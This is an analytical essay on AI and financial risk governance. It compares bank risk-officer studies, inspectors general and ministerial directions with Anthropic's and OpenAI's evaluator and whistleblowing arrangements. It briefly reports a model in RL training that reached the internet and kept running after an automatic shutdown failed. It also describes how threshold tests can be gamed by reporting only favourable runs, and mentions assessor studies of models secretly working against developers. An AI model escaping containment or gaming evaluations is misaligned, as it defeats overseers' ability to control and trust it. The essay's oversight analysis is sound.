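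The immediate response was slower than the decision to pause. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. The month before, OpenAI had given staff 30 minutes to clear its most severe alerts or pause the work.

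### The warnings nobody investigates

Inquiries follow disasters, so they mostly find warnings that leaders ignored. Someone who read only about Archegos would therefore think that leaders usually ignore warnings. Suppose a company's risk unit issues 100 warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, and leaders act on 80 of them. Inquiries would still mostly find warnings from the 20 that leaders ignored.

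| What leaders did | Danger was real | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the warning | 8 harms averted | 72 unnecessary delays |
| Went ahead anyway | 2 disasters | 18 uneventful launches |

Investigators studying the two disasters would find that leaders had ignored a warning before each one. This would be correct, but their reports would not show that the leaders had acted on four in five warnings, or that nine in ten warnings were false alarms.

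OpenAI's handling of users who may be dangerous raises the same difficulty. In February 2026, after the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, news reports revealed that OpenAI staff had discussed beforehand whether to alert police to the attacker's account. To judge how well OpenAI handles such accounts, outsiders would also need to know how many similar discussions concerned people who never hurt anyone, and how often alerting police would have sent officers to a harmless person's home.

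Companies' own announcements are skewed in the other direction, since a company has more reason to publicise a warning it heeded than one it ignored. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed. The disclosure is useful, but outsiders can't tell whether the case was typical.

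Without a record of false alarms, it is also hard to judge the GPT-4o decision. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about nine in ten of the bad ones. If they also feel uneasy about half of the good ones, their unease means only a 17% chance that the update is bad. If they feel uneasy about just one good update in twenty, the chance is 67%, and launching looks much more reckless. OpenAI could work out which rate is closer to the truth if it had recorded its testers' impressions of every earlier update.

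An AI company could correct some of this by publishing how many recommendations its risk unit made each year, and how many its leaders accepted, accepted in part, overrode or left unanswered. Britain already publishes some cases in which ministers override senior officials. The partial and unanswered cases matter because Credit Suisse's top leaders made no formal override on Archegos, so a count of overrides alone would have missed it.

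The unit could make the counts harder to manipulate by logging each recommendation, with its estimate of the danger, before leaders respond. Outside reviewers could then examine a random sample of past decisions, most of which would have ended without harm. They would find it hard to tell whether a heeded warning had been right, because the precautions might have prevented the harm. Further testing can sometimes show whether it was right, as it did when OpenAI confirmed in September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

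### When leaders are right to go ahead

Some overrides are correct. Suppose a delay would cost $5 million and the harm, including harm to the public, would cost $100 million. If the best estimate of the chance of harm is 3%, the expected harm is $3 million and launching is reasonable. At 10%, the expected harm is $10 million and launching is a mistake. Both judgments hold whether or not the harm happens, so the fairest way to judge an override is by what leaders knew when they made it.

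It also matters whether leaders understood the warning. A leader who has listened can describe the unit's concern in terms the unit would accept, answer the evidence behind it and say what would change the decision. OpenAI says it weighed the testers' unease about GPT-4o against the other results before launching, so its decision looks more like bad judgement than a failure to listen.

In September 2020, some of the reasons people at Credit Suisse had for tolerating the breaches were respectable. Archegos held shares in large companies that seemed easy to sell, it had never missed a demand for margin, and the bank could end the swaps at a day's notice. But by January 2021, Archegos estimated that selling everything would take between two weeks and a month, up from an earlier estimate of a few days. The investigators also concluded that the business seemed never to have intended to use its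 contractual rights, because it feared alienating the client. Someone at the bank needed to check whether the original reasons still held, which is easier when leaders write their reasons down and set a date to review them.

Leaders can also read too much into an override that turns out well. Suppose a unit warns of a 10% risk at each launch, and the chief executive thinks it equally likely that this figure is accurate or that the unit is exaggerating a true risk of 1%. One uneventful launch should lower the chance that the unit is accurate only from 50% to 48%. Ten in a row should lower it only to 28%, so two or three are little reason to dismiss the unit.

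The unit needs to know the reason for an override as well. If the chief executive launches on Thursday because 40 volunteers were too few to show anything, the unit can start a larger trial earlier for the next model. If it hears only that the launch is going ahead, it may decide that the next doubtful result isn't worth reporting.

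## Whether stronger authority changes results

A company that wants its leaders to take the risk unit more seriously has several options. In the launch example, it could require the unit's approval before Thursday. It could have the head of the unit report to the board instead of the chief executive. Or it could leave the unit's powers unchanged and have a second evaluator review the file in a few months and report anything the first one left out.

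People often use "independence" for three different measures, and a company can adopt any of them without the others. A veto changes what happens when the unit objects. A new reporting line changes who can reward or punish the head of the unit, and a later check changes what an evaluator risks by keeping quiet.

Most of the numerical evidence comes from banks, because they make thousands of similar decisions and eventually learn which ones were mistakes.

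### Mortgages that need a second decision

The closest thing to a test of a veto is *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014), which studied 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers, who were paid by the volume of loans they made, could approve safer applications themselves, but a risk manager on a fixed salary made the final decision on riskier ones. The risk managers never met the borrowers and worked from electronic files and from calls and emails with the loan officer. In one case, a risk manager refused a loan for an old house because the buyers hadn't budgeted for the repairs it clearly needed and couldn't afford them.

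The bank's software gave each application a rating, with higher numbers meaning more risk. From May 2009, if a loan covered 90–100% of the property's value, a loan officer could approve ratings up to 5, but ratings of 6 to 8 needed a risk manager. Applications just on either side of that cutoff were otherwise similar, so a sudden change in defaults there was probably due to the risk managers' involvement.

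Loans rated 6 defaulted less often than loans rated 5, even though 6 is the worse rating. Within two years, 2.54% of the loans rated 6 had defaulted, compared with 4.36% of those rated 5. Berg estimated that involving a risk manager cut the odds of default by 66%. A second method, which compared loans before and after the rule changed, put the reduction at almost 60%. Before May 2009, when neither rating needed approval, there was no such drop between 5 and 6.

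Some loan officers changed their figures to avoid a review. The bank's system had stored the figures they first entered, so Berg could correct for this. The correction reduced the estimated effect only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Berg attributes the effect to the two employees wanting different things, like a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The effect was about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, so the risk managers probably weren't just making up for beginners' mistakes. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg compared them to the devil's advocate, the church official who argued against making someone a saint. This official knew no more than anyone else and seldom got a candidate rejected, but his presence kept the other side careful. The bank's risk managers, by contrast, refused about one application in five.

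DeYoung (2014), a discussant of the study, called the results large and very robust in *Session on “Risk Management”* but wanted to know more about what lay behind them. The study can't show how much the veto itself contributed. Berg compared loans that a risk manager could refuse with loans that no risk manager had to approve. The bank didn't try having a risk manager advise on the file while the loan officer decided. An adviser would also have noticed the missing repair budget, but a loan officer paid by volume would have had good reason to ignore that advice, so the veto probably accounted for some of the effect.

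### The price of refusing

The bank also lost some good loans by requiring a risk manager's approval. Of the applications that loan officers could approve alone, 43% became loans, compared with 28% of those that needed a risk manager, about a third fewer. Berg's rough calculation was that if a check removes a third of the loans and halves the default rate among the rest, the removed loans would have defaulted at twice the average rate. The average near the line was about 5%, so only about 10% of the lost loans would have defaulted within two years.

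Refusing the loans was still probably right. A 10% chance of default over two years is about 5% a year, and the bank expected to recover about 69% of a loan of this type after a default. The expected loss was therefore about 1.6% of the loan each year, while the bank's margin was about 1%. But the risk managers would have looked wrong nine times in ten to anyone who followed up the refused loans one by one.

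A risk unit with a veto over AI launches would have the same problem, but without records like the bank's to justify its decisions. Most of the launches it stopped would probably have been harmless, and it could rarely prove that a particular one would have caused harm.

The bank blamed its risk managers, not the loan officers, for excessive defaults, which gave the managers a reason to turn down anything doubtful. They also had an unwritten commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which limited how many they could refuse. A quota like this works for thousands of mortgages, but it would be dangerous for an AI company with five major launches a year. If its risk unit had to let four of the five go ahead, a refusal in February would leave it unable to stop a worse model in October.

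### Chief risk officers in the financial crisis

Two studies of American banks examined the standing of the chief risk officer (CRO), not the power to block decisions. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, followed 72 large banking groups from 1995 to 2010. They scored each on whether it had a CRO, whether the CRO was an executive officer and among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also rose if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with experience in finance.

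The study measured risk as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For a bank whose score was one standard deviation higher, the fall was 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on the method, which would reduce the typical fall of 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. The larger estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, so lasting differences between cautious and reckless banks can't explain it.

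A change in a bank's attitude could still explain the link between strong risk functions and lower risk, because a bank that becomes more cautious may take fewer risks and promote its CRO at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by using the improvements that other banks of similar size had made to their risk functions after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The link survived, but they still thought that both the risk function and the bank's attitude were important in practice. They also found that the banks with the worst losses in 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did.

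The title of chief risk officer (CRO) alone gave banks little protection. The share of the banks with a CRO rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, when a severe financial crisis was under way. When Ellul and Yerramilli analyzed the parts of their score separately, smaller share-price falls during the crisis were associated mainly with the quality of the board committee, not the CRO's relative pay, though neither part alone could explain all of the results. An active board committee may matter because it gives the CRO someone to tell about risks.

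*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared banks' share returns by whom the CRO reported to, over the 18 months from July 2007 and after allowing for size, capital and other characteristics. Returns were 24 percentage points higher at banks whose CRO reported to the board, and 28 points lower at banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither reporting line. These differences are very large, given that the average bank in the comparison lost 26%.

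These results are also fragile. Aebi and colleagues started with 372 banks but could compare reporting lines for only 85, mostly large ones. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. If one of the seven had done 70 points worse, that group's average would have fallen by 10 points. The researchers also had no statistical method to rule out that well-run banks chose to have the risk officer report to the board but survived the crisis for other reasons.

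Other formal arrangements helped less. Having the CRO on the bank's executive board made no clear difference. By the study's estimates, banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met at least six or seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times.

Aebi and colleagues warned that a strong risk function might lower a bank's returns in normal times. Its benefits would then appear only in a crisis, and shareholders might earn less for years before seeing any. An AI company's leaders could be even less patient if competitors kept releasing models without obvious harm.

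### When a successor will read the file

A bank in Argentina got franker reports from its staff without giving anyone a veto. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, followed 100 loan officers who lent to 1,248 small and medium-sized companies. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a company and rated its risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5, so a bad rating could be an admission that the officer had lent too much. The bank's policy was to move each company to a new officer after about three years.

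In the first two years, the ratings became more optimistic and less useful. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings of the same companies. By the end of the third year, when a handover was close, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The officers had evidently been able to tell the two groups apart but had not been reporting the difference.

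Several checks support this reading. A computer rating based only on accounts, repayment history and collateral showed no such pattern, so the companies hadn't become easier to judge. The officers' ratings also improved when the handover didn't happen on time, so the prospect of a successor was enough. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, didn't change their behaviour.

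Hertzberg and colleagues also explained why the officers reported bad news about their own loans. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. If a successor reported the bad news instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors who reported bad news in their first six months suffered no damage, because it reflected on the previous officer's lending.

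These figures imply that an officer who cares only about their career will confess when the chance of exposure is above 50% if exposure hurts twice as much as confession, or above 25% if it hurts four times as much. Early in a relationship, the officer can also hope that the company will recover before anyone checks. An AI evaluator might similarly hope that the next version of a model will fix a weakness nobody has reported.

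In Argentina, the ratings became both more pessimistic and more accurate, even though penalties for silence can produce many worthless warnings. Perhaps this was because each downgrade also hurt the officers. The bank's lending also became more responsive to the ratings and increased on average, so franker reports didn't simply make the bank more cautious.

Rotation doesn't always work this well. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) argues that it depends on information that managers can check. If the evidence is mostly a matter of judgement, managers can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a problem, and both may put in less effort. At an AI company, a second evaluator can rerun a logged test and compare scores, but would find it much harder to show that the first evaluator should have felt uneasy about a model's tone.

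The Argentine officers also had their own lending to hide. Hertzberg and colleagues found that the pattern was stronger among officers who had arranged more loans. An AI risk unit that designs a model's safeguards and then reports on them, as OpenAI's Preparedness team did, is in a similar position. A unit that only runs tests has less to protect, so having a successor might change its reports less.

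### Getting past a cut-off

The more a rule decides by itself, the more people gain by manipulating its inputs. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examines nearly 250,000 consumer loan applications at a bank that relied entirely on a computer rating. Loan officers could not overrule a rating that was too low, but they could change the data and try again.

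*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, an earlier version of the paper, showed that many loan officers made repeated attempts to move loans over the cut-off, and adjusted when the bank changed it. The bank paid them by volume, and officers with poor sales did this more towards the end of the year. Berg and colleagues estimated that the incentives behind this reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

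Whole banks behave similarly towards their regulators. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that when rules tied a bank's required capital to its own risk models, banks systematically underreported risk, and did so most where they gained most from it. This supports Anthropic's argument that very costly safeguards gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

An AI company could get the same result without anyone entering a false number, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold but has a 20% chance of scoring below it on any run of a test. If staff run the test five times and submit only the lowest score, the model has a 67% chance of appearing safe. The obvious defence is to log and report every run. The mortgage bank's records similarly let Berg see which applications had changed.

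One likely reason manipulation did so little damage in the mortgage study is that applications that missed the cutoff went to a risk manager who accepted about four in five, so a loan officer had little to gain by changing the figures. At the other bank, missing the cutoff meant certain refusal. If this is right, staff will be less tempted to manipulate results when crossing a capability threshold sends a model to a sceptical reviewer than when it stops the launch automatically.

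Close supervision can have other drawbacks. Berg cites experiments by Falk and Kosfeld (2006) suggesting that people may put in less effort when they feel controlled. Berg also cites a 2013 study by Brown and colleagues, in which loan officers who faced internal risk controls inflated the subjective part of their assessments. An engineer who expects the risk unit to block a launch could similarly describe a model's odd behaviour as a minor glitch.

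### Influence that comes from being useful

Some risk managers gain influence without any new formal power. For *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) spent five years studying two British banks before, during and after the financial crisis. They wanted to know why risk managers who seemed equally able ended up with different amounts of influence.

Hall and colleagues describe risk managers who built personal connections with decision-makers and created and adapted tools that those decision-makers used. They call the second activity toolmaking. In their account, risk managers compete with every other department for executives' attention. When executives plan with a risk manager's forecast or chart, that manager has a place in the discussion before anyone has to raise an objection.

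Aghion and Tirole would call this real authority, as opposed to the formal right to decide. In the launch example, the unit might build a short dashboard that the chief executive checks every Monday when planning releases. The two worrying results would then appear there next to earlier models' scores, and the unit wouldn't have to push for a meeting.

The study is good evidence of how influence develops, but it covers only two banks and doesn't measure whether the more influential risk managers prevented losses. A chief executive can stop opening a dashboard much more easily than ignore a required signature, so risk managers keep this kind of influence only by remaining useful to executives. That gives them a reason to avoid telling executives things they don't want to hear.

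Formal power can go unused too, as it did when Credit Suisse's risk team approved payments to Archegos that it could have refused.

### Which change has the best evidence

| Change | Best study | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Berg | Odds of default fell by about 60% or more | No comparison with a risk manager who only gives advice |
| Reporting to the board | Aebi and colleagues | Share returns were 24 points higher in the crisis | Only seven banks had this arrangement, and they chose it themselves |
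| Likely exposure by a successor | Hertzberg and colleagues | Ratings began to separate safe companies from risky ones | The officers were rating companies they had lent to themselves |

Berg's study provides the best evidence of better outcomes. In it, a rule sharply reduced defaults by sending some loans to a second person who had different incentives and could refuse them. The study from Argentina provides the best evidence on honest reporting because it compared what people reported with what happened later. It also isolates its cause better than Berg's study does, since nothing else about an officer's job changed as the handover approached. The evidence for moving the reporting line is much weaker because very few banks disclosed enough for anyone to study it, so the reporting line may still matter.

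None of these studies tested the changes together, and each change may depend on the others. For example, a board that receives the unit's reports can't act on what an analyst leaves out unless someone is likely to find it later.

### From loans to AI models

The mortgage result applies most directly to decisions that a company makes often. Berg's risk managers handled thousands of applications, and no single refusal mattered much to the bank. A risk officer who refused to release a company's main product for the year would face far more pressure. Anthropic's requirement that both the chief executive and the RSO approve its Risk Reports is formally similar to the mortgage rule. But the risk managers at Berg's bank had clear reasons to be strict, because they earned a fixed salary and took the blame for defaults. It is unclear from Anthropic's policy whether its RSO has similar reasons.

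The two cases also differ in who bears the loss. A bank that makes a bad mortgage loses its own money, so its owners want a risk manager who refuses bad loans. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company. A veto that protected the public could reduce the company's profits, which would give its leaders a reason to weaken the veto.

AI disasters are also too rare for anyone to repeat Berg's study with them. Suppose a veto halves the chance that a launch causes serious harm. The table shows roughly how many launches with and without the veto a researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard.

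| Chance of harm without the veto | Chance with the veto | Launches needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

The first row is close to the default rates in Berg's study, and a large bank easily makes that many loans. No AI company will make 47,000 major launches. Even if a veto worked as well on AI models as it did on mortgages, the record of disasters wouldn't show it for a very long time, if ever.

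Researchers would have to count something more common than catastrophes. For example, outsiders often find ways around a model's safeguards soon after its release, and a company could check whether this happens less often when the risk unit had to approve the launch. AI companies also release many small updates, so a company could require approval for a randomly chosen half of them and compare the problems users report in each half. But a unit that catches ordinary faults in small updates might still be poor at judging catastrophic risks, or might face pressure over a major launch that it doesn't face over small updates.

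The method from Argentina is easier to transfer because it doesn't need a disaster. Hertzberg and colleagues checked ratings against later defaults, but a company could check an evaluator's report against a second evaluator's tests of the same model. It could tell half of its evaluators in advance that a colleague will rerun their work in three months, then compare how many doubts the two groups report. The second evaluator would need the original logs, enough computing time and a manager willing to hear that the first report was too lenient. The comparison would miss any danger that both evaluators failed to see. But within a year, and without giving anyone a veto, the company could learn whether evaluators are more candid when they expect their work to be checked.

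## Routes to boards, legislators and outside reviewers

An organisation can also send its risk unit's reports to readers the chief executive doesn't control, such as a legislature, a body of trustees or an outside evaluator. These readers are more independent than a colleague who reruns an evaluator's tests, because the colleague works for the same chief executive as the evaluator. The unit still can't stop anything, but leaders who ignore a warning have to consider what these readers will do.

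In the earlier arithmetic, leaders act on one warning in four, and the unit flags only dangers it considers more than 20% likely. If leaders act on half of the warnings that outsiders will also see, because they would rather not explain why they did nothing, the threshold falls to 10%. But leaders may resent a unit that exposes them, and if that doubles what the unit loses by flagging, the threshold goes back up to 20%. Whether an outside reader helps therefore depends on details such as who can start the route, who can block it and whether management finds out.

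### The seven-day letter

Since the Inspector General Act of 1978, American inspectors general (IGs) have reported to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. Twice a year, an IG sends the agency head a report on the office's work. The head must pass it to Congress within 30 days, and may add comments but not change the text. For a particularly serious or flagrant problem, the IG can report at once, and the head then has seven days to send the report to Congress. People in government call this a seven-day letter.

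The agency head always reads the inspector general's letter first and has a week to fix the problem or prepare a reply. The inspector general is therefore still reporting inside the agency, but the head can't let the matter lapse.

IGs rarely send these letters. The acting IG of the Environmental Protection Agency sent one in October 2019 because the agency's chief of staff was refusing to cooperate fully with investigations. That was a sensible use of the power, since an IG who can't get answers has few options left inside the agency.

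The rarity of these letters is hard to interpret. Suppose IGs find 50 serious problems in a year and send one letter. In the other 49 cases, they may have privately mentioned the possibility of a letter, and the agency heads gave way. Or they may have decided that a letter would ruin their relations with the agency, and put all 49 problems in routine reports that few people read. To tell which happened, a researcher would need to know how quickly agencies fixed the 49 problems and whether anyone had mentioned a letter.

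An agency head can also break the rule. A similar seven-day deadline applies when the IG for the intelligence agencies receives an urgent and credible complaint from an employee. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, after consulting the Justice Department, did not forward a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The IG, Michael Atkinson, told the congressional committees that the complaint existed, and they obtained it within weeks. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. The route worked because Atkinson could tell the committees that the director was withholding a complaint, even though he couldn't disclose its contents.

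### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight, because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again.

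An IG who reads that ruling learns that the notice rule can make a dismissal slower and more embarrassing but probably can't prevent it. The second reader was still there, but writing for that reader had become personally riskier.

The best evidence of what followed comes from USAID's inspector general (IG) office, which reportedly held back critical reports for fear of retaliation after its head lost his job that February. This is only one office, and its situation was unusual because the administration was dismantling the agency it audited. The number of IG reports across the government wouldn't show whether other offices held back too. It could fall simply because new IGs need time to start audits, and an office can publish as many reports as before while choosing safer subjects.

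### An objection that a minister must answer in writing

In Britain, senior officials cannot veto a minister's spending, but they can force the minister to respond to their objections. The top civil servant in each department is usually also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister proposes spending that the accounting officer considers improper, unlawful, unworkable or poor value, the officer must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. If the minister gives it, the officer carries out the policy. The department normally publishes the exchange, and Parliament's spending watchdog receives a copy.

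In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, asked for a ministerial direction on the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. He wrote that there wasn't enough evidence for him to conclude that the plan would deter people from crossing the Channel, so he couldn't call it good value. He didn't claim that it would fail to deter them. The home secretary, Priti Patel, directed him to proceed. Rycroft's position was close to that of a risk unit with an ambiguous test result, because he could put his uncertainty on record without having to prove that the minister was wrong.

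The procedure also makes it risky for the official to stay silent. If the spending goes wrong after a direction, Parliament holds the minister responsible, but it can hold the official responsible if the official never asked for one. Asking is therefore a normal part of the job, and an ambitious official has a selfish reason to do it.

Ministerial directions don't always prevent bad decisions. In 2015 Cabinet Office officials objected to a £3 million grant for Kids Company, a children's charity. Ministers directed them to pay it, and the charity closed within days of receiving the money. But the letters showed afterwards who had given warnings and who had made the decision, which nobody could easily establish at Credit Suisse.

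The number of directions also has to be interpreted carefully. Officials requested many in 2020, mostly because ministers were setting up pandemic schemes too fast for anyone to assess their value, rather than because trust had broken down. The top official at the tax authority, for example, requested one for a scheme that subsidised restaurant meals.

An AI company could copy this rule without giving its risk unit any power to refuse. In the launch example, the unit's head would write on Monday that the unit can't call the model safe based on the evidence. The chief executive could still launch on Thursday, but only by signing a direction that goes to the board. If the chief executive were travelling and didn't sign, the launch would wait. Delay would no longer favour the launch, so the unit would have the most useful feature of a co-signature.

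### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, a board member must be among the recipients. The company promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the person who made the report.

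The board gets an update every quarter on these reports, including the ones that investigators rejected, so a manager can't keep a complaint from the directors simply by finding it groundless. If investigators confirm a breach that involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

Anonymity protects people less in a small team. If only four people saw the results of the volunteer trial, a manager who reads an anonymous complaint about it can narrow the author down to four people. An evaluator might prefer to make an informal inquiry about whether something would count as a breach, an option Anthropic added in February 2026, because it lets them raise a doubt without accusing anybody.

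The main limit of this channel is that it covers only breaches, so an analyst can't use it to report a danger that involves no breach. Suppose an analyst estimates a 40% chance that a threshold has been crossed, and the chief executive and the RSO read that estimate and approve the launch anyway. They have followed the procedure, so the analyst has no breach to report. The analyst would have a better case if the published summary hid the doubt, since Anthropic states in its policy that it intends its Risk Reports to be direct and candid.

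A review that Anthropic published in October 2024 shows what a search for breaches can find. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters, and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which could hide a real danger. Both were departures from its written rules. Anthropic dropped many fixed requirements when it rewrote those rules in February 2026, so it now has fewer to break.

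OpenAI's channel is broader. Its background note on the policy for raising concerns describes a 24-hour hotline, open since April 2024, where employees can report anonymously. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office. The policy itself treats AI safety concerns separately from misconduct and invites staff to speak up about anything that could create a serious risk to society. An evaluator could use that wording to report a concern they think is 40% likely to be real, even if no rule has been broken.

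AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading developer had published. At the time of its comparison, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs. But OpenAI's staff could still have felt unsafe after the dismissals of October 2026, even with a good policy, because people judge a channel by what happens to those who speak up.

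### When the trustees ask for a second opinion

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of all or any part of a Risk Report without the chief executive's consent. The trustees can ask for a public or private review, and they must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's success shouldn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic continuing to work with them.

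Reviewers see the whole report, apart from legal exceptions. They assess whether its reasoning holds up and whether Anthropic's public redactions are reasonable. They must also disclose whether a redaction hides something that matters to a disagreement they have with Anthropic. They have to keep confidential details secret, but Anthropic can't otherwise restrict what they publish, including complaints about how it treated them.

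The trustees' power to consult independent experts makes an evaluator's written comments more valuable. The comments go to the trustees with the Risk Report, so a trustee who reads that a draft was too optimistic can ask an expert whether the evaluator was right. The evaluator doesn't have to approach the trustees, and so doesn't have to accuse anyone.

The review comes late, however. Anthropic sends the report to the board after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. It sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of that, and asks for comments within 30 days. A launch planned for Thursday would be more than a month old by the time those comments were due. The company hopes to move outside reviews ahead of the board's own review, and may require this later.

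Anthropic must commission a review, even without a request from the trustees, if it has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and if the public report leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the RSO, the board or the trustees can each declare that the report leaves out too much, so none of them can block that declaration alone. Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the company's own finding, which came very close to the threshold in 2026.

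### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

One way for a model to cross that threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

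METR noticed the difference because it had access to both versions. It calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both wordings are defensible, as they were for the 40 volunteers, but a reader will take "less than two" to mean that the model is on the safe side of a line and "roughly two" to mean that nobody can be sure. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

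This episode is unusually good evidence of where a finding gets softened. Anthropic's experts wrote down the doubt, and it was still in the version their leaders read, but it was missing from the public one. An internal unit can thus be quite frank with its chief executive while the public gets a softened account, and only someone with access to both versions can tell.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

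In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. METR was already working inside Anthropic at the time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access, and also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that the six employees got company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions.

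METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

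METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

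The table matters because, as in Dye's model, bad results are easiest to hide from readers who don't know that any results exist. METR has the right to reveal each important redaction, so readers can know when evidence has been withheld. But they still can't infer that the hidden evidence is alarming, because a company would hide a valuable training method for commercial reasons whether or not it was dangerous. They have to trust METR's judgement of what it saw, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

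Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, because METR isn't independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. On the first point, Gyges could quote METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

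Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly contradicted Anthropic about how close Anthropic's models were to a threshold. METR's willingness to do that counts against the first objection but doesn't answer the third. Anthropic could end METR's access, and both sides know it, whereas a bank can't refuse access to its regulator's examiners. In this sense METR is another unit with escalation-only authority, except that it can escalate to the public.

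METR's presence could encourage Anthropic's own evaluators to record their doubts, because an outsider may later point out that those doubts were reasonable. As at the bank in Argentina, evaluators have a reason to be candid when somebody else may read the file. But managers who dislike seeing private estimates compared with public ones could ask for more cautious private estimates. If future private reports read just like the public ones, either the public reports have become more candid or the private ones have become less so.

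### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge of "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is standard practice for security flaws, because early publication helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that OpenAI's own tests are weak, because attackers can't exploit that so directly.

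On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes much of what each will do.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
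| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

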